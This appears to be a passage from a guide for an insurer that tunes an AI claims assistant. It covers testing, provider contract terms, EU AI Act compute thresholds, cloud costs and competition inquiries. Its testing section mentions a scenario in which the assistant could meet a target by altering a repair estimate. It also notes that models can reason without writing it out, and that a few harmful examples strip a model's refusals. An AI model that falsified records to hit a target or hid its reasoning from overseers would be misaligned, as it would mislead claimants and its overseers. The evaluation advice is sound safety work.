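| Tasks with several steps and a temptation | The assistant could meet its target by altering a repair estimate | Misbehaviour when the model acts on its own |

The last set needs practice systems with no access to real records. It is worth building if the assistant uses tools, because Anthropic found that safety training based on ordinary chat hadn't prepared Claude 4 for tool use.

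Before training, the insurer should run every set on the untuned model, using the standing instructions it plans to use in deployment, and save the answers as a baseline.

The insurer should also have experienced adjusters check a random sample of the training examples. If 5% of the examples are wrong, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of them. For a reinforcement job, the insurer's tests of the grader should include wrongful refusals that would save the insurer money.

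After training, the insurer should repeat the same tests with the same instructions and compare the results. If the model passes all of 300 randomly chosen requests, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate on requests of that kind is below about 1%. If the model passes all of 30 requests, the limit rises to about 10%.

Reading the model's written reasoning may help, but it isn't enough. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. When the assistant uses tools, the insurer should check what it did, such as which records it opened and changed.

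If the tuned model fails, the insurer can correct the data, add harmless examples or lower the learning rate, and then retrain. Going back to an earlier checkpoint may not help much. Cao and colleagues found that, in a typical run that weakened refusals, about 40% of the increase in harmful answers came in the first 25 of 200 steps.

The insurer shouldn't put the failed test questions into the training file, because the model could learn to pass them without improving elsewhere. The insurer should keep at least one test set that never influences the training, and rerun all the tests whenever it retrains the model, even if the data hasn't changed.

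## Service terms and the EU AI Act: who answers for a tuned model

If the insurer's assistant copies someone else's text, the insurer's contract with its training provider helps decide who pays. Such contracts shift much of the risk to the customer once it tunes a model. In the European Union, the AI Act also places legal duties on the companies that develop and use AI models, but it almost never treats a customer that tunes a model as the model's legal provider, however much the tuning has changed the model's behaviour.

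### Customer data

| | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Service Terms, May 11, 2026 | Service Specific Terms (ownership clause as of 2024) | Product Terms, June 2026 update | Service Terms of Use, January 10, 2026 |
| Can the provider train its own models on customer data? | Not on data sent to Bedrock or Nova Forge | Only with permission | Only with permission | No |
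| What rights does the customer have in the tuned model? | Exclusive use | Sole use | Exclusive use | The company claims no ownership of the customer's changes |
| Limits on building other models | No generating training data unless the service allows it | No similar or competing products | Some model makers add their own bans | No competing products |
| Copyright indemnity after tuning | Yes, unless the tuning caused the infringement | Covers Gemini, but the list doesn't mention tuned versions | Excludes early-access previews | None |

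Providers revise these documents often. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks them automatically, captured a version of Amazon's terms dated October 13, 2026. The insurer's lawyers should read the version in force when it signs up.

An insurer could easily miss an exception in Amazon's terms on customer data. AWS (2026) lists services whose content it may store and use to improve its own AI. Bedrock and Nova Forge aren't on the list, but Textract, which reads scanned documents, and Transcribe, which turns speech into text, are. If an insurer used Textract and Transcribe to prepare old claim forms and phone calls for training, Amazon could use that material to improve its AI, and perhaps store it in another region, unless the insurer opted out first.

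Thinking Machines Lab's *Service Terms of Use* (2026) bar the company from using customers' content to develop its technology. However, the attached data processing agreement allows the company to anonymise personal data and use it for its own purposes. That agreement appears to take priority for personal data, so the insurer should ask whether anonymised claims could be used for training.

### Ownership of the tuned model

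Under the AWS terms, the insurer has exclusive use of its tuned model, and Amazon may access it only to run the service or comply with the law. The terms also forbid customers from extracting the weights.

Google's position was similar in 2024, when its terms gave customers sole access to the Google models they had tuned. According to a copy of the terms in the Japanese guide *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, Google also claimed no ownership of a customer's adapter if it contained none of Google's existing intellectual property. According to Google Cloud, Google replaced the term "Fine-Tuned Google Model" with "Modified Google Model" on May 29, 2026, and changed the definition. Google may have wanted a term that covered more kinds of training, since it released reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash the following month.

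Thinking Machines lets the customer keep the rights to its changes and retains its own rights in its base models. This is more generous, but the customer has to download its work in time. Either side can end the standard agreement at any time, and the company then promises only reasonable efforts to keep the files available for 30 days. It makes no such promise to a customer whose account it closed for breaking the rules.

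### Acceptable use

Thinking Machines' standard terms could stop the insurer from using Tinker for much of its work. Customers may not upload legally protected information, such as health and financial information. An injury claim usually contains both. Removing names might not be enough, because a description of someone's injuries is still health information. The insurer would probably need a separate enterprise agreement, which can override the standard terms.

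Some rules also apply to weights the customer has downloaded. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), dated July 15, covers the weights the company releases and any modified versions of them. The insurer's lawyers would need to work out how this policy fits with Inkling's Apache licence.

SAMexpert, a licensing consultancy, reports that since June 2026 Microsoft's AI code of conduct has applied to every model deployed on Foundry, including those from other developers. Microsoft also makes customers responsible for anyone who uses the products they build on its cloud. If the insurer lets independent brokers use its assistant, it has to make sure they follow the rules too.

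Enforcing such rules can mean storing customers' data. ConductAtlas reports that in June 2026 Amazon changed its terms to let Bedrock keep certain models' inputs and outputs for up to 30 days, solely to detect abuse. An insurer with strict rules on keeping medical data should check whether the change covers its model.

### Building other models

Amazon's restriction applies even to customers who don't compete with it. Under the AWS terms, customers can't use Amazon's AI services to generate content "for the express purpose of training an AI model" unless the service permits it. The insurer could therefore breach the terms by having Nova write 5,000 sample letters and then training a Qwen model on them. Letters that Nova had already written in ordinary use are probably safer, because the insurer didn't generate them for training. Amazon invites Bedrock customers to train on their stored logs.

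Google bars customers from using its AI services to build similar or competing products, and Thinking Machines has a comparable rule. A claims assistant for an insurer's own staff is clearly not a competing product. A start-up that tunes a model on Tinker and sells access to it may be competing, because Thinking Machines also sells access to models. Thinking Machines allows commercial use in customers' own products, but the start-up should get written confirmation that its product is allowed.

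Outside developers can add their own restrictions. Microsoft passes on terms from the image-model developer Black Forest Labs that forbid using its models' output to train any other AI model. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* warns that sellers may add their own terms. The insurer therefore needs to know which model produced each machine-written example in its training file.

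### Who pays for a copyright claim

AWS promises to defend customers against copyright and similar claims about the output of its Nova models, including those customised through Forge, and to pay the resulting costs without a cap. This promise, called an indemnity, doesn't apply if the customer tuned the model and the infringement would not have happened without that tuning.

If the insurer's training letters include paragraphs copied from a competitor's guide and the assistant repeats them to a claimant, the insurer would have to defend itself. If the assistant instead repeats a newspaper article that the untuned Nova would also have reproduced, Amazon should still defend the insurer.

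Proving which case applies may be hard, especially if Amazon has retired the untuned model by the time someone sues. The insurer should therefore keep its training file and the baseline answers it saved from the untuned model. Amazon requires customers to keep enough records for it to assess whether they qualify.

The indemnity also doesn't apply if the customer interferes with the available filters or fails to turn them on. A customer with permission to loosen Nova's content moderation should ask whether doing so affects the indemnity. The two open-weight models that customers can tune on Bedrock aren't on Amazon's list of covered products.

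Google offers two indemnities, one for the data it used to train its models and one for what they generate. Google Cloud lists the generally available versions of Gemini as covered but doesn't mention tuned ones. Reinforcement fine-tuning for Gemini 3.5 Flash came out as a preview, which may affect coverage. In May, Google clarified that using a preview component in a finished service doesn't cancel its unrelated commitments for that service, but this doesn't settle whether a model tuned with the preview is covered.

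Microsoft's version, the Customer Copyright Commitment, excludes early-access previews, which customers may not use in production anyway. SAMexpert reports that in June 2026 Microsoft removed the commitment from Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI assistants, without announcing the change.

Under Thinking Machines Lab's terms, only the customer gives an indemnity. If someone sues the company over a customer's tuning job, the customer must cover the company's costs without any cap. The company's liability is normally limited to the customer's fees for the past 12 months, or $100 if that is more.

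The indemnities from Amazon, Google and Microsoft cover intellectual property. They would not compensate a claimant whose valid claim the assistant had refused.

### When a customer becomes the provider under EU law

Since August 2, 2025, the EU has placed duties on providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. A provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms to the public. The EU presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

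Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the modified model if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats training that uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original model as an indicator of such a change.

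A company that crosses the threshold has documentation, copyright and data-summary duties only for its modification of the original model. If the original model carries systemic risk, the company also takes on the duties for such models.

A common estimate of the computing needed for training is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the weights should change. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, a third of which is 3 × 10^24.

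If the insurer tunes this model on 30 million tokens, or about 8,800 claims with their letters, the training takes 1.8 × 10^19 operations, about 1/170,000 of the threshold. Training a LoRA adapter instead would take about a third fewer operations, because the computer doesn't have to calculate changes to the original weights.

A reinforcement job also generates the answers the model learns from, which adds about two operations per parameter for each token. If a claim and its letter take 3,400 tokens, a job with 200 claims, eight answers to each and 15 passes takes roughly 6.5 × 10^19 operations in total, or about 1/46,000 of the threshold.

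### Could training from an early checkpoint come close?

Nova Forge customers can train on far more data, so they are the most likely to cross the threshold. Suppose the insurer has 10 billion tokens of old claims files and trains a 100-billion-parameter checkpoint on them. If 30% of the training mix is Amazon's data, each pass through the claims files processes about 14 billion tokens, and four passes process about 57 billion.

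| Training | Tokens processed | Operations | Distance below 3 × 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning job | 30 million | 1.8 × 10^19 | About 170,000 times |
| One pass through the claims files alone | 10 billion | 6 × 10^21 | 500 times |
| Four passes, mixed with Amazon's data | 57 billion | 3.4 × 10^22 | Nearly 90 times |
| Enough to reach the threshold | 5 trillion | 3 × 10^24 | None |

Even the largest of these jobs falls far short of the threshold. Starting from an earlier checkpoint might lower the threshold, since an unfinished model has used less computing. If Amazon had saved the checkpoint halfway through training, and the Commission treated that checkpoint as the original model, the insurer would reach the threshold at 2.5 trillion tokens, which is still about 44 times the largest job.

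However, the Commission has a different rule for cases where the customer can't be expected to know the original computing figure and can't estimate it. For a model that carries systemic risk, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of 10^25. For any other general-purpose model, it is about 3.3 × 10^22, a third of the 10^23 figure the Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. The four-pass job would just exceed this lower threshold.

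So training from an early checkpoint could make the insurer a provider, but probably only if the original developer kept its computing figure secret. The job might not be very expensive. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the training would take about 24,000 chip-hours, or $72,000 at $3 an hour. An insurer planning a job this large should ask Amazon for the original figure in writing before starting.

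### Why the Commission measures computing

The Commission accepts that the amount of computing used is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. It chose this measure because a single number reflects both model size and the amount of training data, and developers can estimate it fairly easily. It also expects that modifications using a lot of computing are more likely to change a model significantly.

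This works reasonably well for capabilities, but badly for safety behaviour. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples was enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. A job that small doesn't teach a model much, but it can give anyone who asks access to dangerous knowledge the model already has. That could plausibly increase systemic risk, which is part of the Commission's test.

The one-third figure is only an indicator, so the Commission could in principle decide that a much smaller tuning job had changed a model significantly. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. Most customers will still treat the figure as the rule, and it gives them certainty. A test based on behaviour would require every customer to compare its tuned model with the original, and two training runs on the same data could produce different results.

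Lowering the threshold alone would do little for safety. Most duties for ordinary general-purpose models concern documentation and copyright, so more companies would report on their training data without necessarily checking whether their models still refused harmful requests. A lower threshold would matter more for models with systemic risk, whose providers have to evaluate them and deal with the dangers they find.

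The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on August 2, 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Duties that depend on the use

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, which depend on the system's purpose, not on the amount of computing involved. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not handling insurance claims. The insurer's claims assistant would therefore probably not count as high-risk on that basis. The same tuned model would count as high-risk if the insurer used it to set life insurance premiums.

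For a high-risk system, a company's duties depend on its role. The provider must manage the system's risks, check the quality of its data, design it so that people can oversee it, and assess whether it meets the legal requirements. A deployer, the company that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor its performance and keep its logs for at least six months. An insurer must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before using AI to price life or health cover.

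An insurer that builds its own pricing system and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer. If it buys a finished system, it starts as the deployer, but it also becomes the provider if its tuning counts as a substantial modification. That means a change that wasn't planned for in the original assessment and that affects the system's purpose or its compliance with the rules.

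There is no minimum amount of training below which a customer can't become responsible for a system. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples could change how an insurer's system prices cover for older applicants, and so make the insurer responsible for the whole pricing system. The same job would be far too small to make the insurer the provider of the underlying model.

The Act originally applied these high-risk duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as insurance pricing. Older guides may give the wrong date, so the insurer should check the current text of the Act. The proposal didn't change the one-third threshold, which the Commission can revise without new legislation.

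Even if the claims assistant isn't high-risk, the insurer can't simply let it refuse claims unsupervised. EU data protection law already restricts important decisions about people that software makes alone. Where it allows them, it generally gives people the right to human review. The insurer will need adjusters with the time and authority to overrule the model.

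## Why tuning runs in a few companies' data centres

An insurer that trained and ran its claims assistant on its own machines could avoid many of these contract terms, but it would have to pay for the machines even when they were idle. Renting is usually cheaper, which explains why customers rent, but other factors affect how many companies they can rent from.

### The cost of idle machines

In mid-October 2026, the median advertised price for renting one Nvidia H100 was $3.53 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). A server with eight of them would therefore cost about $28 an hour. If the insurer keeps one running around the clock but has work for it only 10% of the time, each useful hour costs $282:

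cost per useful hour = hourly price / share of time in use = $28.24 / 0.10

If the server is busy 70% of the time, the cost falls to $40.

For training alone, the insurer could rent the server for three hours, pay $85 and give it back. But the finished assistant has to be ready whenever a claim comes in, and keeping the server for a whole year costs about $247,000.

A provider can keep its servers busier by sharing them among customers. Suppose each customer needs one server 10% of the time, independently of the others. With n customers, the average number of servers in use is 0.1n. The standard deviation, which measures how much the number typically differs from that average, is √(0.09n). A provider with enough servers for the average plus two standard deviations can meet demand about 98% of the time.

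| Customers | Servers in use on average | Servers the provider needs | Share of time in use | Cost per useful hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 10% | $282 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 33% | $85 |
| 100 | 10 | 16 | 63% | $45 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 119 | 84% | $34 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,060 | 94% | $30 |

Sharing among a thousand customers instead of one cuts the cost by about $249, but going from a thousand to ten thousand cuts it by less than $4. Sharing therefore gives customers a strong reason to rent, but little reason to choose one of the largest companies.

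Real customers' demand often rises together, because many offices are busy during the same hours. This favours providers with customers in many time zones. Tuning jobs also help providers even out the load, since most can wait until the servers are quiet.

This arithmetic applies to AI computing generally. Tuning with LoRA adapters adds a further saving, because customers can share a base model.

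### Scarce chips

Customers can rent a server by the hour only if a cloud company has one to spare. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, describes internal documents the agency obtained from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2023, one of the cloud companies wrote that it couldn't serve a growing number of startups that needed "bursts of GPU capacity to train or fine tune" models but couldn't commit to long contracts.

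Tuning customers are especially likely to have this problem because they need a lot of computing for a few hours and then none for months. When chips are scarce, cloud companies prefer customers who pay every day. According to another document, a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs, which encouraged hoarding.

The shortage seems to have eased for older chips. EconoTimes' October price sample drew on 34 providers, so a customer who wants a few H100s has many companies to ask. Newer chips cost much more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November, though it used a different kind of measure. At that price, a server with eight B200s would cost $76 an hour, and a customer who used it 10% of the time would pay $762 per hour of use.

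Large models also need a lot of memory. Even the smallest version of Ergo needs an eight-H100 server, so an insurer with ten claims a day needs the same server as one with several thousand.

Building more capacity is expensive. According to the FTC, Amazon's capital spending reached $30.5 billion in the first half of 2024. *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) reports that the company forecasts $220 billion for all of 2026. Very few companies can spend on that scale, though a company that only wants to tune small models doesn't have to.

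### The providers' own chips

Google and Amazon also design AI chips, called TPUs and Trainium. When the FTC staff wrote their report, customers could use these chips only through the two companies' clouds. Software written for one kind of chip often won't run on another. Nvidia's CUDA works only with Nvidia's chips, and Amazon's Neuron only with Amazon's, so a developer that switches chips has to rewrite the code that interacts directly with the chip.

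Changing clouds can be slow even when the chips stay the same. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud. Public changes to its code suggest that the move was still under way 17 months later.

An insurer that uses a managed tuning service doesn't write code for the chips, so it avoids this difficulty, and the choice of chip affects it mostly through price. A cloud company that designs its own chips depends less on Nvidia and may be able to charge less than a smaller rival that has to buy every chip. According to Herrera, Amazon is competing on price mainly in inference (running a finished model), where customers are most sensitive to cost and less tied to CUDA. *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* (Haranas, 2026) describes Amazon's latest system, in which one kind of chip processes the prompt and another speeds up writing the answer.

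### Data, staff and discounts

The text used to tune models is usually easy to move, so the common claim that computing follows data, because large collections are slow and expensive to move, is a weak explanation for where tuning runs. The insurer's 10 billion tokens of old claims would take up about 40 GB, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could upload in under six minutes. A typical tuning file is thousands of times smaller.

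Getting a new provider approved is a bigger obstacle. If the insurer keeps its medical records with Amazon, its lawyers and security staff have already approved Amazon for that data, and a new provider would have to go through the same review. The claims database is also at Amazon, where a grader can consult it. These are good reasons to stay with a provider, but they favour whichever company the insurer chose years ago, even if that company's tuning service is poor.

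Expertise is also scarce, though much more so for building models than for tuning them. One company told the FTC that only a few groups in the world understood how to train a large language model. In 2024, the heads of three AI startups, Inflection, Character.ai and Adept, took senior jobs at Microsoft, Google and Amazon respectively, as part of wider deals. An insurer can tune a model without such experts if it has someone who can prepare data and judge results, because a managed service does most of the remaining work.

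Cloud providers give discounts to customers who commit to spending. The FTC found that Google publicly offered about 56% off some GPU machines to customers who committed for three years. These customers pay about 44% of the normal price for every hour, whether or not they use the machine, so they save money only if they would otherwise rent it more than about 44% of the time. An insurer that tunes a model twice a year would not save money by committing.

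A broader commitment can still influence where that insurer tunes. Suppose it has promised to spend $1 million a year with one cloud company and must pay any shortfall. If it is on course to spend $960,000 and tuning counts towards the total, a $30,000 tuning job there adds nothing to its bill, so no rival can beat that on price, however efficient it is.

### What tuning adds

Most of the forces above would also affect a company that only used ready-made models. When the provider keeps the weights, tuning ties the customer to it more strongly than those forces do. An insurer that uses a standard GPT model can now buy it from several clouds and switch if one raises its price. If the insurer tunes o4-mini on Foundry, only Microsoft can run the tuned model.

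A tuning job that takes one afternoon can therefore tie the insurer to one provider for every claim over the next year or two. Training often costs much less than those requests, so a provider could sell training cheaply and make its money on the requests. The insurer avoids this tie if it tunes an open-weight model and keeps the weights.

### Investment that returns as cloud spending

Cloud companies have also invested heavily in the developers whose models they sell. FTC staff studied three of these partnerships, using evidence the companies supplied up to September 2024. The investment figures in the table come from public reports.

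| Partnership | Investment | Cloud spending the developer promised |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, not counting any promise tied to the latest $4 billion invested |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The staff called this arrangement "circular spending". Anthropic's September 2023 contract with Amazon required it to spend $4 billion on AWS over five years. If Amazon invests $4 billion, gets it all back as cloud revenue, and spends 60 cents to provide each dollar's worth of service, it has spent a net $2.4 billion and owns shares it bought for $4 billion. The 60 cents is an illustration, and the benefit is smaller if Anthropic would have bought the same services anyway.

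One cloud company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated its investment and the spending commitment. FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the investments and spending commitments as linked. In one document, a cloud company reasoned that its risk was limited because it could resell the equipment or use it internally if its partner ran out of money.

Some of the agreements also restricted what developers could do elsewhere. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider and had built a supercomputer solely for it. In at least one partnership, the developer couldn't release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud, and couldn't keep a substantially better model for its own customers.

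The cloud companies gained information as well as revenue. One could see how many customers its partner had and how the partner's revenue changed each week. Another planned to train its own models on its partner's output. One described its partnership as a "bridge" that would help it learn to build leading models itself. Since all three develop AI models, some of this information could help them compete with the companies they had invested in.

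These documents are good evidence of what the companies wanted, because the companies wrote them for internal use, but they are weaker evidence of harm to competition. The staff didn't assess whether anyone had broken the law or collect evidence from rivals, and said that judging the effect on competition would need more facts and a legal analysis. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, joined by Commissioner Melissa Holyoak, supported the report only in part.

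### How the deals have changed

Exclusivity has weakened a good deal since then. Under the terms OpenAI announced in October 2025, products it developed with other companies and sold through its API still had to run on Microsoft's cloud. A later amendment removed that limit, and according to Microsoft, OpenAI can now sell all its products on any cloud. They still appear first on Microsoft's, unless Microsoft can't support what they need and chooses not to. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. It also receives a share of OpenAI's revenue until 2030, up to a cap.

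OpenAI's models soon reached Amazon's Bedrock. On December 1, OpenAI (2026) said they had been running there for less than six months and had grown faster than any other provider's. Slashdot's *OpenAI Models Are Now On All Three Major US Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that all three large American clouds have offered them since Google Cloud added them in October.

The old pattern continues, though. Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд* that Amazon completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI ahead of schedule, and that AWS is to be the exclusive outside cloud provider for OpenAI Frontier, a platform for companies' AI agents. Sweezy (2026) reports in *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* that Microsoft has released its own models that compete with OpenAI's. This kind of rivalry between partners concerned the FTC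 staff, though it doesn't show that Microsoft used OpenAI's confidential information to build its models.

OpenAI's models are now sold more widely, but customers still can't tune any of the closed ones on Bedrock.

Anthropic also sells Claude on all three clouds. AWS remains its primary cloud provider and training partner, according to a statement published by the investor GIC. Anthropic's stock market filing of November 2 disclosed how much it has promised to pay the three providers. The figures below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

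| Cloud company | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic owes these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity. If it spends less than it committed to with Google or Amazon, it has to pay the difference. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. With Microsoft, it can also cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft hasn't delivered. The table excludes another $125–150 billion of TPU computing that Anthropic expects to buy from Google between 2028 and 2031.

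Most of this money is no longer circular, since it will have to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors. *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists an Amazon investment of $5 billion in April 2026, with up to $20 billion more to follow. With the earlier $8 billion, that makes $33 billion at most, so at least $77 billion of the promised $110 billion has to come from elsewhere. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion, about a ninth of what Anthropic must spend with it.

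The dependence is mutual. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon equal about 19% of the future business AWS had under contract at the end of September. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, when its revenue was $17.0 billion. An amendment on November 10 raised its total commitments from $895.4 billion to $900.9 billion, with $70.7 billion due within a year, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The amount due within a year is slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, although the company also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments.

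Compared with the partnerships the FTC studied, these deals leave Anthropic freer to choose between suppliers but commit it to far larger payments. Its long contracts reserve capacity that smaller customers might otherwise have rented, but they may also encourage cloud companies to build data centres they wouldn't otherwise have built. The contracts could therefore make it easier or harder for an insurer to rent eight GPUs for an afternoon.

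### What pulls the other way

Tuning is one of the strongest reasons to leave the large data centres. If training makes a small model good enough at handling claims, the insurer no longer needs a server that can hold a giant one. A model with 27 billion parameters fits on one H100, which costs about $31,000 a year at the October price, compared with $247,000 for a server that can hold Ergo. Low use then matters much less, because an idle chip wastes an eighth as much money as an idle server. Sharan Gurunathan of Presidio, an AWS partner quoted by Haranas, expects smaller models to become more important for edge AI, which runs on or near the equipment that uses it.

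The insurer would have to test the small model carefully, because a model trained on ordinary claims may fail on unusual ones that a larger model would handle. The saving would also have to cover the cost of those mistakes and of the staff who look after the server.

Customers can also rent from specialist GPU clouds, sometimes called neoclouds. EconoTimes reports that an index of actual transactions with these companies stood at $2.74 per H100 hour in October, 22% below the median advertised price. They can run any open-weight model, though they can't offer a tuned Gemini or Nova. The table of shared servers suggests that a specialist with a thousand customers can get nearly all the benefit of sharing.

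Even the largest developers use suppliers outside the three big clouds. Google, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for only about 31% of the total commitments in Anthropic's November 2 filing. In May, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), and either side can end that agreement with 90 days' notice. Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). That would make it less dependent on cloud companies, but would add only one more very large company to the list of owners.

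A third option is to bring the provider's equipment to the customer. On December 2, Amazon announced that customers could run Claude in their own buildings through AWS AI Factories (*AWS and Anthropic bring Claude on-premises via AI Factories*, 2026). The customer provides space and power, while AWS installs and operates the chips, storage and network. This equipment processes prompts and answers on site, and Amazon says its staff can't access them during inference. The Turkish bank Akbank and the Brazilian oil company Petrobras are among those planning to use it.

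An AI Factory could suit an insurer whose medical records can't leave the building. But each one serves a single customer or a group that the customer chooses, so the insurer loses most of the savings from sharing unless others join it. A group of hospitals and insurers under the same regulator might keep the machines busy enough. The announcement covers inference, so an AI Factory doesn't give the insurer a tuned Claude.

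### Ownership, location and control

When people say AI is becoming centralised, they may mean that a few companies own the machines, that the machines sit in a few places, or that a few companies control the models. AI Factories show why it helps to separate these meanings, since one can change without the others.

| Arrangement | Who owns the machines? | Where are they? | Who controls the model? |
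|---|---|---|---|
| A tuned Gemini | Mostly Google | Data centres that Google chooses | Google |
| Claude in an AI Factory | Probably AWS, which installs and runs them | The customer's building | Anthropic and AWS |
| A tuned open-weight model on a GPU cloud | The GPU cloud or its lenders | The GPU cloud's data centre | The customer, if it keeps the weights |
| A tuned open-weight model on the insurer's server | The insurer | The insurer's building | The insurer |

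The name on a service often doesn't show who owns the hardware behind it. Microsoft rents some of its GPU capacity from other companies, and told investors in October that some of it was arriving late, according to Sean. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a plan from earlier in 2026 in which a specially created company would borrow about $36 billion, buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. The data centres would reportedly be in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. Investors would finance the Google-designed chips, and Anthropic would decide which models ran on them.

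The insurer's choice depends on which kind of concentration worries it. If a rule requires medical data to stay on site, location matters most, and an AI Factory may be enough. If the insurer fears that a shortage will push up its costs, it should look at who owns the machines and how many other companies rent out similar ones. To protect itself from losing a tuned model, it needs the weights and the right to run them, even if it rents every chip from Amazon.

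## Competition inquiries and the cost of changing provider

A customer that doesn't hold its tuned model's weights can change cloud providers but can't take the model with it. Competition authorities in the UK and the EU have investigated why so few cloud customers switch. Much of their work so far has dealt with the cost of moving data, which is a tiny part of the cost of switching for a customer with a tuned model.

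### What the UK inquiry found

The *Cloud services market investigation*, which the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished in July 2025, concluded that competition in the market is not working well. UK customers spent £10.5 billion on cloud services in 2024, and their spending had grown by nearly 30% a year since 2020.

The CMA estimated these market shares for 2024, covering the UK and the European Economic Area:

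| Company | Raw computing, storage and networking | Services for building and running applications |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 30–40% | 20–30% |
| Amazon | 30–40% | 10–20% |
| Google | 5–10% | 5–10% |

Managed tuning fits best in the last column, where the market looks less concentrated. But the smaller companies there rely on other companies' computing infrastructure, so the CMA thinks they put little competitive pressure on the largest providers.

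Fewer than 1% of customers switch cloud provider each year. This could mean that customers are happy, and they did tell the CMA that cloud providers offer quality and innovation. But Microsoft and Amazon had also earned returns well above their cost of capital for several years, which strong competition would normally prevent. The CMA calculated that if prices were 5% above the competitive level, UK customers would pay about £500 million a year more.

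The CMA blamed low switching partly on egress fees, which providers charge for moving data out of their clouds. It also blamed technical differences between clouds and a lack of staff who know more than one.

Microsoft's software licensing was a separate problem. Amazon and Google pay Microsoft for products such as Windows Server and the database software SQL Server, sometimes more than Microsoft charges its own cloud customers. If the insurer's claims database runs on SQL Server, keeping it on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, may be cheaper. That would give the insurer a reason to tune its model there too, whether or not Foundry is the best tuning service.

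The CMA did not object to discounts for committed spending, because it found that rivals can compete against them profitably. Even if a rival can't win an individual tuning job on price, it can bid for the whole contract at renewal.

### The CMA's view of AI

The CMA concluded that AI was "yet to materially alter the competitive dynamics" of the cloud market, although some cloud companies had told it that AI was changing how they compete. Few customers were renting servers with AI chips, and most of the customers who did were AI developers. Selling access to models was still a small part of the three largest providers' business, and AI played a limited role in how customers chose a cloud.

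The CMA expected this to change. An insurer might pick Amazon for its tuning service and later move its claims database there so that a grader can use it. If many customers did this, a strong position in AI would help a provider sell ordinary cloud services too. The CMA found other cloud companies significantly weaker in AI, so Microsoft, Amazon and Google would benefit most.

### The remedy and what happened next

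The inquiry group recommended that the CMA's board prioritize investigating whether Microsoft and Amazon should have "strategic market status" in cloud services. This status would let the CMA set binding conduct rules for each company.

Microsoft and AWS both objected, according to *U.K. Watchdog Doubles Down on AWS, Microsoft Competition Concerns*. Microsoft said the market had "never been so dynamic and competitive", pointing to record investment and rapid changes driven by AI. AWS called the proposed action unwarranted. Microsoft is right that investment is high, but the CMA had noted that high investment could also deter new rivals.

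In March 2026 the CMA's board chose not to open a formal cloud investigation for the time being. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) sets out voluntary steps by Amazon and Microsoft. UK customers now have 180 days to move their data out free of charge when they leave, up from 90 days at Amazon and 60 at Microsoft. They can qualify by leaving a single service, so an insurer could move its fine-tuning from Microsoft Foundry to Amazon Bedrock and keep everything else on Azure. Both companies also agreed to link their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's.

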